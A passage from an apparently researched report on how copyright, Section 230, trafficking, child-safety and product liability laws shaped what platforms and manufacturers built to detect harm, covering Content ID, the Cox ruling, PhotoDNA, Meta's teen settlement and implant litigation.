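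YouTube's Content ID system produced about 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which cites YouTube's latest transparency report. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. In 10,698 cases, the claim reached the point where the copyright owner had to sue to keep the video down, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit. Owners took the advertising revenue in more than 90% of claims. By December 2024, YouTube had paid them over $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system, about $3 billion more than two years earlier.

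Litigation risk could explain why YouTube built Content ID, which the statute did not require, but it doesn't explain well why the system grew to handle billions of claims. Content ID appeared within months of Viacom's $1 billion lawsuit, before anyone knew how courts would interpret red-flag knowledge, so YouTube had good reason to show that it was doing something. The risk in American courts fell after YouTube's victories, yet the company kept expanding the system.

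In September 2006, six months before Viacom sued, YouTube signed a licensing agreement with Warner Music and promised technology that would identify the label's music and report royalties. YouTube could not share revenue from a song without knowing which videos contained it. Record companies were threatening to sue at the time, so YouTube was under legal pressure when it made this deal too. Schultz argues that the safe harbor strengthened YouTube's position in such negotiations, because a copyright owner who refused its terms would have to rely on takedown notices. If he is right, the law lowered the price of a licence, but YouTube still needed a matching tool to carry out the licence.

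Revenue best explains why Content ID lasted. An ordinary filter would block an infringing video and lose the advertising revenue, but Content ID can leave the video up and split that revenue between YouTube and the copyright owner. YouTube therefore loses much less by detecting infringement, and the owner may prefer an unauthorised copy to no copy. YouTube would have had much less reason to keep improving a tool that could only block videos.

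Most of the services that Urban and colleagues studied had the same safe harbor as YouTube but no filter. YouTube differed in how much music and video it hosted, the advertising it could sell beside them, and the small number of large companies with which it could sign contracts. YouTube says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools. Rives testified that building a sophisticated filter would cost far more than a startup could afford, and that even ready-made filters were too expensive for young companies. Section 512 allowed Content ID, and the threat of liability probably led YouTube to build it sooner, but a host with a different business would not have built it under the same law.

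### Who gets to use it

Access to YouTube's tools depends on how often other people copy an owner's work.

| Tool | Who may use it | Who finds the copies | Users in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webform | Anyone | The owner | 295,531 |
| Copyright Match Tool | Anyone who has filed a valid removal request, and creators in YouTube's Partner Program | YouTube finds likely copies; the owner reviews them | 173,338 |
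| Content ID | 7,626 approved rightsholders | YouTube, which then applies the owner's standing instruction | 4,454 |

The 4,454 active users of Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Smaller owners can use the system through companies that manage their rights. Without such a company, the composer from the earlier example would have to find the first copy of her album herself. Once YouTube accepted her removal request, the Copyright Match Tool would look for more copies of the removed video, but she would have to decide what to do about each one. Unlike a record label, she could not choose to collect the advertising revenue instead.

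YouTube says the restriction guards against abuse. In the second half of 2023, it judged that more than 6% of the videos reported through the webform were targets of false ownership claims. A false webform request affects one video or a handful, but a bad reference file can affect thousands. One news channel uploaded a reference file containing public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against everyone who had used the footage, including NASA, which had filmed it.

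An independent audit found that restricted access had not prevented such errors. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and recorded which ones Content ID flagged. The system missed 45% of the videos it should have flagged and flagged 45% of those it should have left alone. The researchers blame the wrongful flags on copyright trolls, who claim rights they do not have. Content ID also protected large record labels better than independent ones. The researchers attribute these imbalances mainly to YouTube's access policies, since the matching technology itself is advanced.

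The 45% rate of false flags comes from videos that the researchers knew should pass, so it doesn't show what share of YouTube's claims are wrong. Most real claims may involve popular music that somebody does own. The low dispute rate is also a poor measure of accuracy, because uploaders may not notice a claim, understand the procedure or think the lost revenue is worth disputing. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, but some won only because the claimant missed the deadline.

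### Europe's duty to prevent infringement

In 2019, the European Union moved part of the burden to large platforms. Under Article 17 of its copyright directive, a platform that gives the public access to large amounts of user uploads is itself liable for the infringing ones unless it meets several conditions. It must make best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep particular works off its service when their owners have supplied the necessary information. It must also remove material promptly on notice and try to stop it from returning.

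Filters are the only practical way for a platform with millions of uploads to comply, although the directive does not mention them and forbids a general duty to monitor. When Poland challenged the rule, the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2022 that such platforms would in effect have to use automated recognition tools. It upheld Article 17 on the understanding that platforms may not use filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Services less than three years old with annual turnover below €10 million have lighter duties, which partly answers the objection that filters would ruin startups.

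Under Article 17, owners still have to tell platforms about their songs, because a platform does not have to block a song it has not been told about. In practice the rule requires something like Content ID, where the owner supplies reference information and the host scans uploads. It would probably spread matching tools to large platforms that lacked them, increase filter suppliers' sales, and lead platforms to block more lawful uploads.

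YouTube's figures are a poor test of these predictions. Content ID was already twelve years old when the directive passed. YouTube's first copyright transparency report covered January to June 2021, and EU countries had to apply the new rule by June of that year, so the reports contain almost no data from before that deadline. The totals are also worldwide. The 14% rise in claims in 2025 could come from more uploads, more reference files or more infringement rather than from European law.

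Overblocking has been central to the European debate, and Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a 2021 blog post, presented YouTube's first figures as proof that it happens. The disputes show that Content ID makes many unjustified claims. But in most cases owners leave the video up and take the revenue, so a false claim usually costs the uploader money without blocking the video. The figures also come from a system that began under American law, so they cannot show how much overblocking Article 17 added. They also leave out the filters that smaller platforms buy, where the directive should have had the most effect. Measuring that effect would mean following platforms that had no filter in 2019 and comparing those above and below the size threshold.

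### When notices stopped creating liability

Over roughly two years, a firm that record labels had hired to track piracy sent 163,148 infringement notices to Cox Communications, an American internet provider with about six million subscribers. Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy* reports that Cox cut off just 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, or about one for every 5,100 notices.

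The labels sued Cox in 2018. Cox could not use the safe harbor because a court had already found that it lacked a reasonable policy for repeat infringers. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The appeals court upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which makes one party liable for its part in another's infringement. It reasoned that Cox had kept supplying internet access to people it knew would use it to infringe.

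On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is not liable merely because it serves the public knowing that some customers will infringe. The Congressional Research Service explains that contributory liability now requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for instance by promoting it, or offered a service tailored to it. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses.

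Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but on narrower grounds that would have kept liability possible for knowingly aiding an infringer. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), she reasoned that Cox lacked the necessary intent because it knew which connection had been used, but not which person in the home, café or dormitory had used it. The labels' tracking software could not identify that person either, however many notices it produced.

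Her main objection was that the majority had removed providers' incentive to act against infringers. Providers had kept repeat-infringer policies to earn the safe harbor, which protected them from possible liability. With that risk gone, she argued, a provider could sell a connection to every infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement" (quoted in Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*). Mass Law Blog notes that Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer do anything under such a rule. The majority answered that the DMCA only creates defences to liability and was never meant to impose it.

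The majority's reading of the statute may be correct, but it does not refute her prediction about behaviour. A safe harbor can shape what companies build only if they would face liability outside it. The Court did not tell providers to ignore infringement, as Bercu (2026) objects in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, but its decision removed most of the legal risk of doing so.

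The ruling quickly affected other lawsuits. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* reports that the labels dropped their cases against two other access providers. Potential damages in one of those cases were more than $1.6 billion. In *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*, Van der Sar reports that a third provider, RCN, asked a court to dismiss what it called the last major-label case of this kind. Labels now have much less reason to pay for notices to access providers, because they can no longer build a case simply by counting the notices a provider ignored.

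The Cox ruling does not protect a company that advertises that it ignores copyright notices. The pay-television company DISH had won a $42 million judgment against a Ukrainian host that once marketed its services as "DMCA Ignored" and, by DISH's account, disregarded more than 500 notices. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that a federal judge refused to throw out the judgment after the ruling.

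Hosts such as YouTube may also have more to lose than access providers if they stop handling notices. The ruling did not change vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. Cox escaped that claim because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did. A host that sells advertising beside an infringing video would find it harder to argue that it doesn't profit from the infringement, so it still has some use for the safe harbor. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue online platforms and AI companies over their users' infringement, but the incentive to abandon notice handling should be strongest among access providers.

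It is much less clear whether access providers have abandoned it. Cox Communications' *MAJOR VICTORY* (2026) celebrated the finding that providers "are not copyright police", but that finding concerns liability and does not show that Cox changed its policy. One copyright lawyer told Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* that she did not expect a material shift in online enforcement, partly because Justice Thomas had described Cox's own enforcement efforts in his opinion. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could investigate whether services were dropping the DMCA's requirements. Without such an investigation, outsiders may struggle to tell, because the count of 32 terminated subscribers became public through a lawsuit, and the labels are now dropping the lawsuits that would have produced similar figures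 for other providers.

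## What did Section 230's immunity lead platforms to build?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, including defamation, harassment and scams, even when the platforms know about the post. Copyright is treated differently, and a platform that ignores a copyright notice can lose its protection from liability. Some platforms with Section 230 immunity built elaborate detection tools, and others built almost none. This partly supports both the law's defenders, who credit it with making content moderation possible, and its critics, who blame it for letting platforms ignore harm.

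### Why Congress protected moderation

American defamation law distinguishes publishers from distributors. A newspaper is a publisher, so it can be liable for a defamatory statement in its pages even without proof that it knew the statement was there. A bookshop is a distributor and is liable only if it knew about the statement.

In 1991, a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what appeared on the forum in question. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court considered an anonymous post on a rival service's bulletin boards that accused a brokerage firm of fraud. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because the company used software to screen messages for offensive language and advertised that it controlled its content. Screening messages could therefore make a service liable for any defamation it missed,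 while a service that reviewed nothing was safe until it learned of a particular message.

Congress responded with two protections. Under Section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Section 230(c)(2) protects services that in good faith remove material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, and companies that give people the means to block such material. Neither protection requires a service to moderate anything. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so copyright has its own rules.

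An early case showed how much this left victims to handle themselves. On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the Seattle phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran called AOL the same day, but new advertisements with his number kept appearing. By April 30, he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

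Zeran argued that once he complained, AOL had a duty to remove the posts promptly, tell its subscribers that they were false and screen for more. A text filter for his phone number would probably have caught the later posts. But in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Judge Wilkinson held for the appeals court that AOL had no duty to build one. The immunity barred liability for posts AOL had been notified about, as well as ordinary publisher liability.

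The court's reasons were mostly predictions about behaviour. Under liability on notice, each complaint would force a service to investigate quickly, judge whether a statement was defamatory and decide whether to risk leaving it up. A service could be liable for keeping a message but not for deleting it, so it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. Wilkinson reasoned that liability on notice would also discourage screening, because a service that screened its messages would find more suspicious ones and so increase its own liability.

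Copyright law kept a form of liability for hosts that had been notified of infringement, so it offers a rough test of these predictions. As the court would have expected, hosts had little reason to question dubious notices. But YouTube still built Content ID, and advertising revenue then helped sustain it.

*Zeran v. AOL* (1998), a critique in the *Journal of Internet Law*, argued that the court was wrong to extend the immunity to distributor liability. Congress could have overturned *Stratton Oakmont* and still left services liable for messages they knew about. But other courts largely followed Judge Wilkinson's ruling, so American platforms have had almost no experience, outside copyright, of being liable only for material they know about.

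### Moderation without liability

Large platforms employ thousands of moderators and run classifiers on most of what people post, even though in the simple economic model an injurer with no liability takes no care. The model leaves out the other ways harmful material costs a platform money. Spam, for example, drives away the users whose attention the platform sells to advertisers, so a spam filter pays for itself under any liability rule.

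Advertisers can create a similar incentive. In March 2017, several large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after *The Times* of London found their advertisements beside extremist videos. By December, YouTube reported that its classifiers had flagged 98% of the videos it removed for violent extremism, and its parent company, Google, planned to have more than 10,000 people working on material that might break its rules. Section 230 had not changed, but Germany had just passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that mishandled complaints about illegal posts, so advertisers were not the only source of pressure.

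Pressure from advertisers is a poor substitute for liability when the victim is someone like Zeran. Advertisers don't want their ads to appear beside a beheading, but a false rumour about a private person in a small group does them no harm. A platform's owner can also decide to do without advertisers. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company cut much of its trust and safety staff and lost many advertisers, but it kept the same immunity under Section 230.

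Section 230 therefore explains why platforms could moderate without increasing their liability better than it explains which tools they built. It removed the penalty that Prodigy had faced for screening, so there is probably more moderation than there would have been under *Stratton Oakmont*. It is much harder to say whether there is more than there would have been if platforms had been liable for content once notified of it.

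### Searching for child abuse images

Child sexual abuse material allows a better comparison between companies, because the same federal rule applies to all American platforms and no legitimate user wants the material there. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of disclosures by 15 technology firms, explains that the law does not require them to scan for such material. They must report any they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. Leaving searches voluntary also has a constitutional basis, because if the government forced a company to search its users' files, a court might treat the company as acting for the police and exclude the evidence from a criminal trial.

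The best-known tool for finding the images is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. It converts an image to a standard size without colour, divides it into a grid and measures how brightness changes within each square. The resulting list of numbers stays nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas altering a single pixel completely changes an ordinary file hash. The software flags an image if its list is close enough to that of a known image.

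Matching is effective because the same images recur. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only 48% of the images that companies reported that year were unique, and images of one child have appeared in its submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. But like any matching tool, PhotoDNA misses images that nobody has catalogued.

Cost is a weak excuse for not using PhotoDNA, which Microsoft gives free to qualified organisations, as Fintool notes. NCMEC also shares a list of more than 12.1 million hashes, each of which its analysts have checked at least three times. By the end of 2025, 78 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to send reports had chosen to use that list. Some of the others may use different lists or host no images. Just over 300 companies sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total.

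*Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2026) gives the 2025 figures for eight companies, based on NCMEC's data.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Approximate share of all 21.3 million reports |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | 51% |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | 17% |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | 5% |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | 3.5% |
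| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | 2.3% |
| X.AI | Over 135,000 | 0.6% |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | 0.5% |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | 0.3% |

These counts are only a rough guide to how hard each company looks. Meta has far more users than Grindr, and a company that encrypts messages can see less of what they contain. Amazon's reports concerned possible abuse images in data for training AI models, and NCMEC found nothing in the reports that could help identify an offender or a victim.

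Apple's number of reports is harder to explain by size. Apple made 267 reports in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's announcement of a lawsuit against Apple for failing to use available detection technology. In 2021, Apple announced its own matching tool, NeuralHash, for photos uploaded to iCloud, but it dropped the plan after privacy advocates objected. Apple sells devices partly on a promise of privacy, whereas Meta sells advertising on services where strangers can meet. Since the reporting rule was the same for both, the difference in their tools must come mainly from their products and business models.

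The law can still stop companies from using a voluntary tool. When European Union privacy rules first barred platforms from scanning for abuse material in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. They stayed low until the EU passed a temporary exemption, which expired on April 3, 2026. The drop is good evidence that most of the reports had come from scanning rather than user complaints. It also supports the argument for Section 230(c)(2), since companies with their own reasons to search may still need legal permission.

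The reporting duty has done less to improve the quality of reports, partly because federal law leaves most of their contents to the company. A report can therefore meet the legal duty and still be of little use to the police. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had occurred. The share was more than half for some companies, including X.AI, Grindr and Amazon AI Services, though NCMEC saw significant improvements from all three in early 2026. False alarms also waste investigators' time, as The Washington Times (2026) points out.

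Companies have also built tools together without any duty to do so. They exchange warnings about suspicious accounts through Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition. The group's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* describes another project, in which Meta, Google, NCMEC and the non-profit Thorn enabled companies with different video-matching systems to search the same database. Sharing such a tool is cheaper than building one at each company, and no company loses customers to a rival by sharing.

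Public scrutiny may have pushed some companies further. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can order platforms to disclose which detection tools they use. Its release *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts* lists changes since its reports in 2022 and 2023. Discord and Snap had begun analysing language to detect grooming, and Microsoft and Snap had begun using tools to find previously unknown abuse material on Xbox and Snapchat. The timing is consistent with disclosure having prompted these changes, but the companies may have planned them anyway.

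### Removing immunity for sex trafficking

In April 2018, Congress narrowed Section 230 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The law exposed platforms to some civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Many platforms responded to the prospect of liability for trafficking by closing services. If liability creates a demand for detection, they should have started to look for trafficking instead. Craigslist shut its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, before the bill became law. Other websites closed sections that often hosted sex advertisements and terminated sex workers' accounts, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Brookings points to studies suggesting that the loss of these sites pushed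 some sex workers into more dangerous work on the street.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that after FOSTA many platforms in the commercial sex market had moved their servers and domain names overseas, and buyers and sellers had scattered across smaller sites. But federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site in the market, five days before FOSTA took effect, and GAO concluded that nobody could separate the effects of the law from those of the seizure. The closure of Craigslist's personals is better evidence about FOSTA because it came before the seizure.

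GAO identified at least 11 federal criminal cases against people who controlled such platforms between 2014 and 2020. Prosecutors used FOSTA's new crime in only one, and mostly relied on older racketeering and money-laundering laws. One person sought damages under the same part of FOSTA, and a court dismissed the case in March 2021. GAO's Gretta Goodwin told Filter that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA* blames courts for reading the law too narrowly. Platforms reacted to the threat of liability under FOSTA even though prosecutors and victims rarely used it.

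GAO's report describes no new tool for detecting trafficking, but it focused on prosecutions and damages, so it could have missed a tool inside a large social network. It does contain evidence that screening got worse on some sites. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors this market, told GAO that Backpage's successors might be unable to attract or afford technical staff who could screen advertisements as Backpage had.

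The limited information available to platforms helps explain why they closed services. Justice Department officials told GAO that advertisements rarely, if ever, indicate that someone is being forced to sell sex. A classifier that analyzes only the advertisement therefore has little evidence of coercion to detect, and a platform that relies on it could still be liable for any case it misses. For a general website that earns little from personal advertisements, closing the section costs less and removes nearly all the risk.

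A later law, the REPORT Act of 2024, had a more visible effect on detection statistics. It required platforms to tell NCMEC about child sex trafficking and online enticement that they became aware of, and raised the fines for knowingly failing to report. Child sex trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, which NCMEC attributes to the Act. Platforms could meet the new duty without closing any services, and an honest report did not expose them to damages. But the increase doesn't prove that they built new tools, because they may have started to report cases that their moderators had previously found but not reported.

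### Suing over the design instead of the posts

Lawyers found a way around Section 230 by suing platforms over their own features. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at over 100 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that showed the user's speed. Two of the families argued that Snap had designed a dangerous product, because many users believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100 miles per hour.

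In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar this claim. The families alleged that Snap had a duty to design a reasonably safe product, which it could have met without monitoring or removing what users posted. Snap removed the speed filter a few weeks later. Deleting a feature may be the easiest response to a claim about it, and websites similarly deleted whole sections after FOSTA.

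Lawsuits over social media addiction extended the argument to features that a platform would not readily give up. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a child's mental health. The following month, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to apply the immunity to the state's claim that Instagram's design injures children. Neither decision ordered Meta to build a tool, because the California jury could only award money and the Massachusetts ruling only allowed the case to proceed.

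The specific requirements came from a settlement that followed an August 2026 trial in Oakland, brought against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Less than ten days after the four states took Meta to trial, the company settled with a much larger group of attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports payments of up to $17.1 billion, plus more than $1 billion in a separate agreement with Texas. The states had also accused Meta of violating federal privacy law by collecting information from children under 13.

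Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and the published accounts describe the following features. Each requires Meta to know something about its users that it might otherwise have no reason to learn.

| Feature for teenagers | What Meta has to know to apply it |
|---|---|
| Age assurance | Whether someone who claims to be an adult is one |
| Two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram | Which accounts belong to the same teenager, and their combined time |
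| Block from midnight to 6 am | The user's age and local time |
| Muted notifications during school hours | The user's age and when school takes place |
| New controls for parents | Which adult is responsible for which teenager |
| Some independent auditing | Whether the other features work |

Age assurance is the main detection tool here, since the other features don't protect a teenager who passes as an adult. The features do not include a classifier for posts that promote self-harm or eating disorders because of the states' legal theory. A claim that Meta should have removed such posts would face a Section 230 defense, so the states built their case around compulsive use and Meta's own statements about the risks. Design liability therefore encourages platforms to identify young users and limit their time, but leaves the detection of harmful posts largely voluntary.

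The timing suggests that the litigation influenced Meta before the settlement too. The states filed their complaint on October 24, 2023, according to PPC Land, and Meta introduced more restrictive Teen Accounts the following year, though it was also facing public criticism and new legislation. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that both the trial evidence and pending legislation in California had pushed the company to settle.

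Competition helps explain why Meta had not imposed the limits on its own. Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt them too, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. A platform that introduces strict limits alone loses their attention to its rivals without necessarily reducing the harm. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. These lawsuits could put other platforms under the same pressure.

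A settlement can also produce tools that a legislature could not require without risking a constitutional challenge. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some critics think several of the terms would violate the First Amendment if a law or court imposed them. Because Meta agreed to the terms, a court is less likely to ever decide the question. Other companies have not agreed to them and could still challenge a law that required the same features.

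### Does the immunity cover what an AI system writes?

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is hard to describe the company behind it as a mere host. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, thinks it does not cover content that ChatGPT creates, Reason reports. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI output.

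The closest ruling came in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated text and images for the advertisements, with only "inspiration from the scammers". A federal trial court accepted that Section 230 would not protect Meta if this was true. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the ruling unprecedented, but the court made it before hearing any evidence. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the ruling does not bind other courts.

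Some AI features are closer to hosting other people's words than to writing new ones. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the immunity often survives when a system only extracts quotations or snippets from other people's work, as a search engine does. Many products both quote and generate text. An AI summary of restaurant reviews might quote one customer's false accusation of food poisoning and invent another. To keep its immunity, a company could limit the feature to exact quotations, which would prevent some invented accusations but would not detect any.

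Ordinary liability rules determine what a company without immunity needs to build. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after the radio host Mark Walters sued over false statements that ChatGPT had made about him. Quinn Emanuel reports that the court applied ordinary principles of fault. The court treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce hallucinations as evidence that the company had not been negligent, which gives developers a reason to invest in accuracy and document that work. But it also found that, because of ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact. A warning costs far less than a system that checks claims about real people, but it doesn't detect false claims.

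## What did product liability lead manufacturers to build?

Manufacturers of physical goods have no legal shield like Section 230. Under product liability law, a person injured by a product can sue its maker over a manufacturing defect, a design defect or a failure to warn, and each type of claim gives makers a reason to do a different kind of testing.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own design, such as a cracked seal in one insulin pump. The manufacturer is strictly liable for any injury the defect causes, however careful its inspectors were, so it has an incentive to improve its inspections.

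A design defect in a pump affects every pump built to that design. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a guide that many courts follow, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on liability for software, describes this test as closer to negligence than to strict liability. The test gives a manufacturer a reason to compare designs before selling one, and to keep the results that show why it rejected the others.

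The company must also warn about risks it knew or should have known about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker's lawsuit over asbestos, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert who keeps up with research and tests the product. A manufacturer that never tests its insulation can therefore still be liable for failing to warn about what the tests would have revealed, whereas a video host can avoid a copyright duty by not learning about particular infringing uploads.

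The duty to warn can continue after the sale. Under the *Restatement*, it depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify and reach the people in danger, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. Courts rarely require makers of ordinary products to monitor them constantly, but they expect drug makers to follow medical research and reports of side effects. A register of owners makes this duty easier for a pump company to meet but also more likely to apply, since a seller that cannot find its customers may not have to warn them.

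Regulators impose duties that overlap with product liability. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires device makers to report certain injuries and malfunctions, so a pump company may have built its complaints database more because of the FDA than because of the courts.

### Liability costs and research spending

In 1990, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that American product liability was severe and unpredictable enough to hold back innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, tested the idea by comparing liability costs with research spending at large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average liability cost in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research would have spent 2.3%.

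The effect turned negative at very high liability costs, and ten industry groups were at or near that point in the mid-1980s. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which fits the growing number of lawsuits over design. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) judged that the more extreme claims that lawsuits reduced research appeared to have no basis in fact.

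The comparison doesn't prove that liability caused the spending, because inventive firms may attract more lawsuits. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi reports that industries with high patent rates also have high liability costs relative to sales, and he accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate. He is more pessimistic than the 15% figure suggests, stressing that very high liability discourages new products that might have been safer. But at the average firm's level of liability, more liability still went with more research.

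Many American states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and other non-financial harm. A second study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017), found that laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were followed by less patenting of medical devices, especially in fields where malpractice claims were most common. A 2016 draft of the paper put the fall at about 14%. According to a summary for the Cato Institute, the data cover 1985 to 2005 and assign each patent to its inventor's home state.

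Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make injuries less likely, so a cap on damages reduces demand for those devices. If so, holding the user of a technology liable can lead its maker to invest in research. Device companies sell nationally, however, so a state's cap would mainly affect inventors in that state if they work closely with local doctors.

The history of anaesthesia suggests that liability can lead hospitals to adopt safety devices. In the mid-1980s, when malpractice claims had made anaesthesia expensive to insure, Harvard's teaching hospitals set minimum standards for monitoring patients. Pulse oximeters, which detect a fall in blood oxygen before the patient shows visible signs of trouble, soon became standard in American operating theatres.

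Patent counts cannot show whether this happened more widely. A patent for an alarm that detects a failing battery counts the same as a patent for a battery that fails less often. A patent also doesn't show that anyone used the invention, and companies have little reason to patent their test procedures or the software that sorts their complaints. Patent studies can therefore show whether liability affected invention in general, but they provide little evidence about detection.

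### Five cents' worth of plastic

Liability can also make a company leave a market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after a jaw implant failed. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of these implants. Surgeons began to find that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and in 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits.

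The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each jaw implant, for a total revenue of a few thousand dollars. In all, 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits against it. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or over $60,000 per lawsuit.

DuPont had long told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they would have to rely on their own medical judgment. It often cited research on harmful reactions. After the lawsuits, it stopped selling materials for any permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also withdrew after similar litigation over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers. Many of the others demanded that customers promise to cover any liability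 and prove they had the insurance to do it.

A simple model explains the withdrawals. Suppose a supplier charges implant makers a price p, demand is 1 − p, and each unit brings an expected liability cost of l. The supplier's profit is (p − l)(1 − p), which is highest when p = (1 + l)/2, so it passes on half of any increase in liability to its customers. As the price rises, fewer implant makers can afford to develop new products. Nobody will pay more than 1, so if l is greater than 1, no price covers the liability and the supplier leaves.

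Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Implant patents by American firms also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. A general loss of confidence in implants is a less likely explanation, since it should have affected demand for both groups' products. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change noticeably, because implants were a small part of their business.

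In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant, while implant makers remained liable. Implant patenting recovered relative to other devices four to five years later. The study's analysis of this recovery is only illustrative, but the timing fits the idea that suppliers' liability had held innovation back.

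### When the device maker is the defendant

Unlike DuPont, implant makers could redesign the implants. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. It matched their FDA applications with 37 groups of federal lawsuits, which contained more than 215,000 cases against 16 of the companies.

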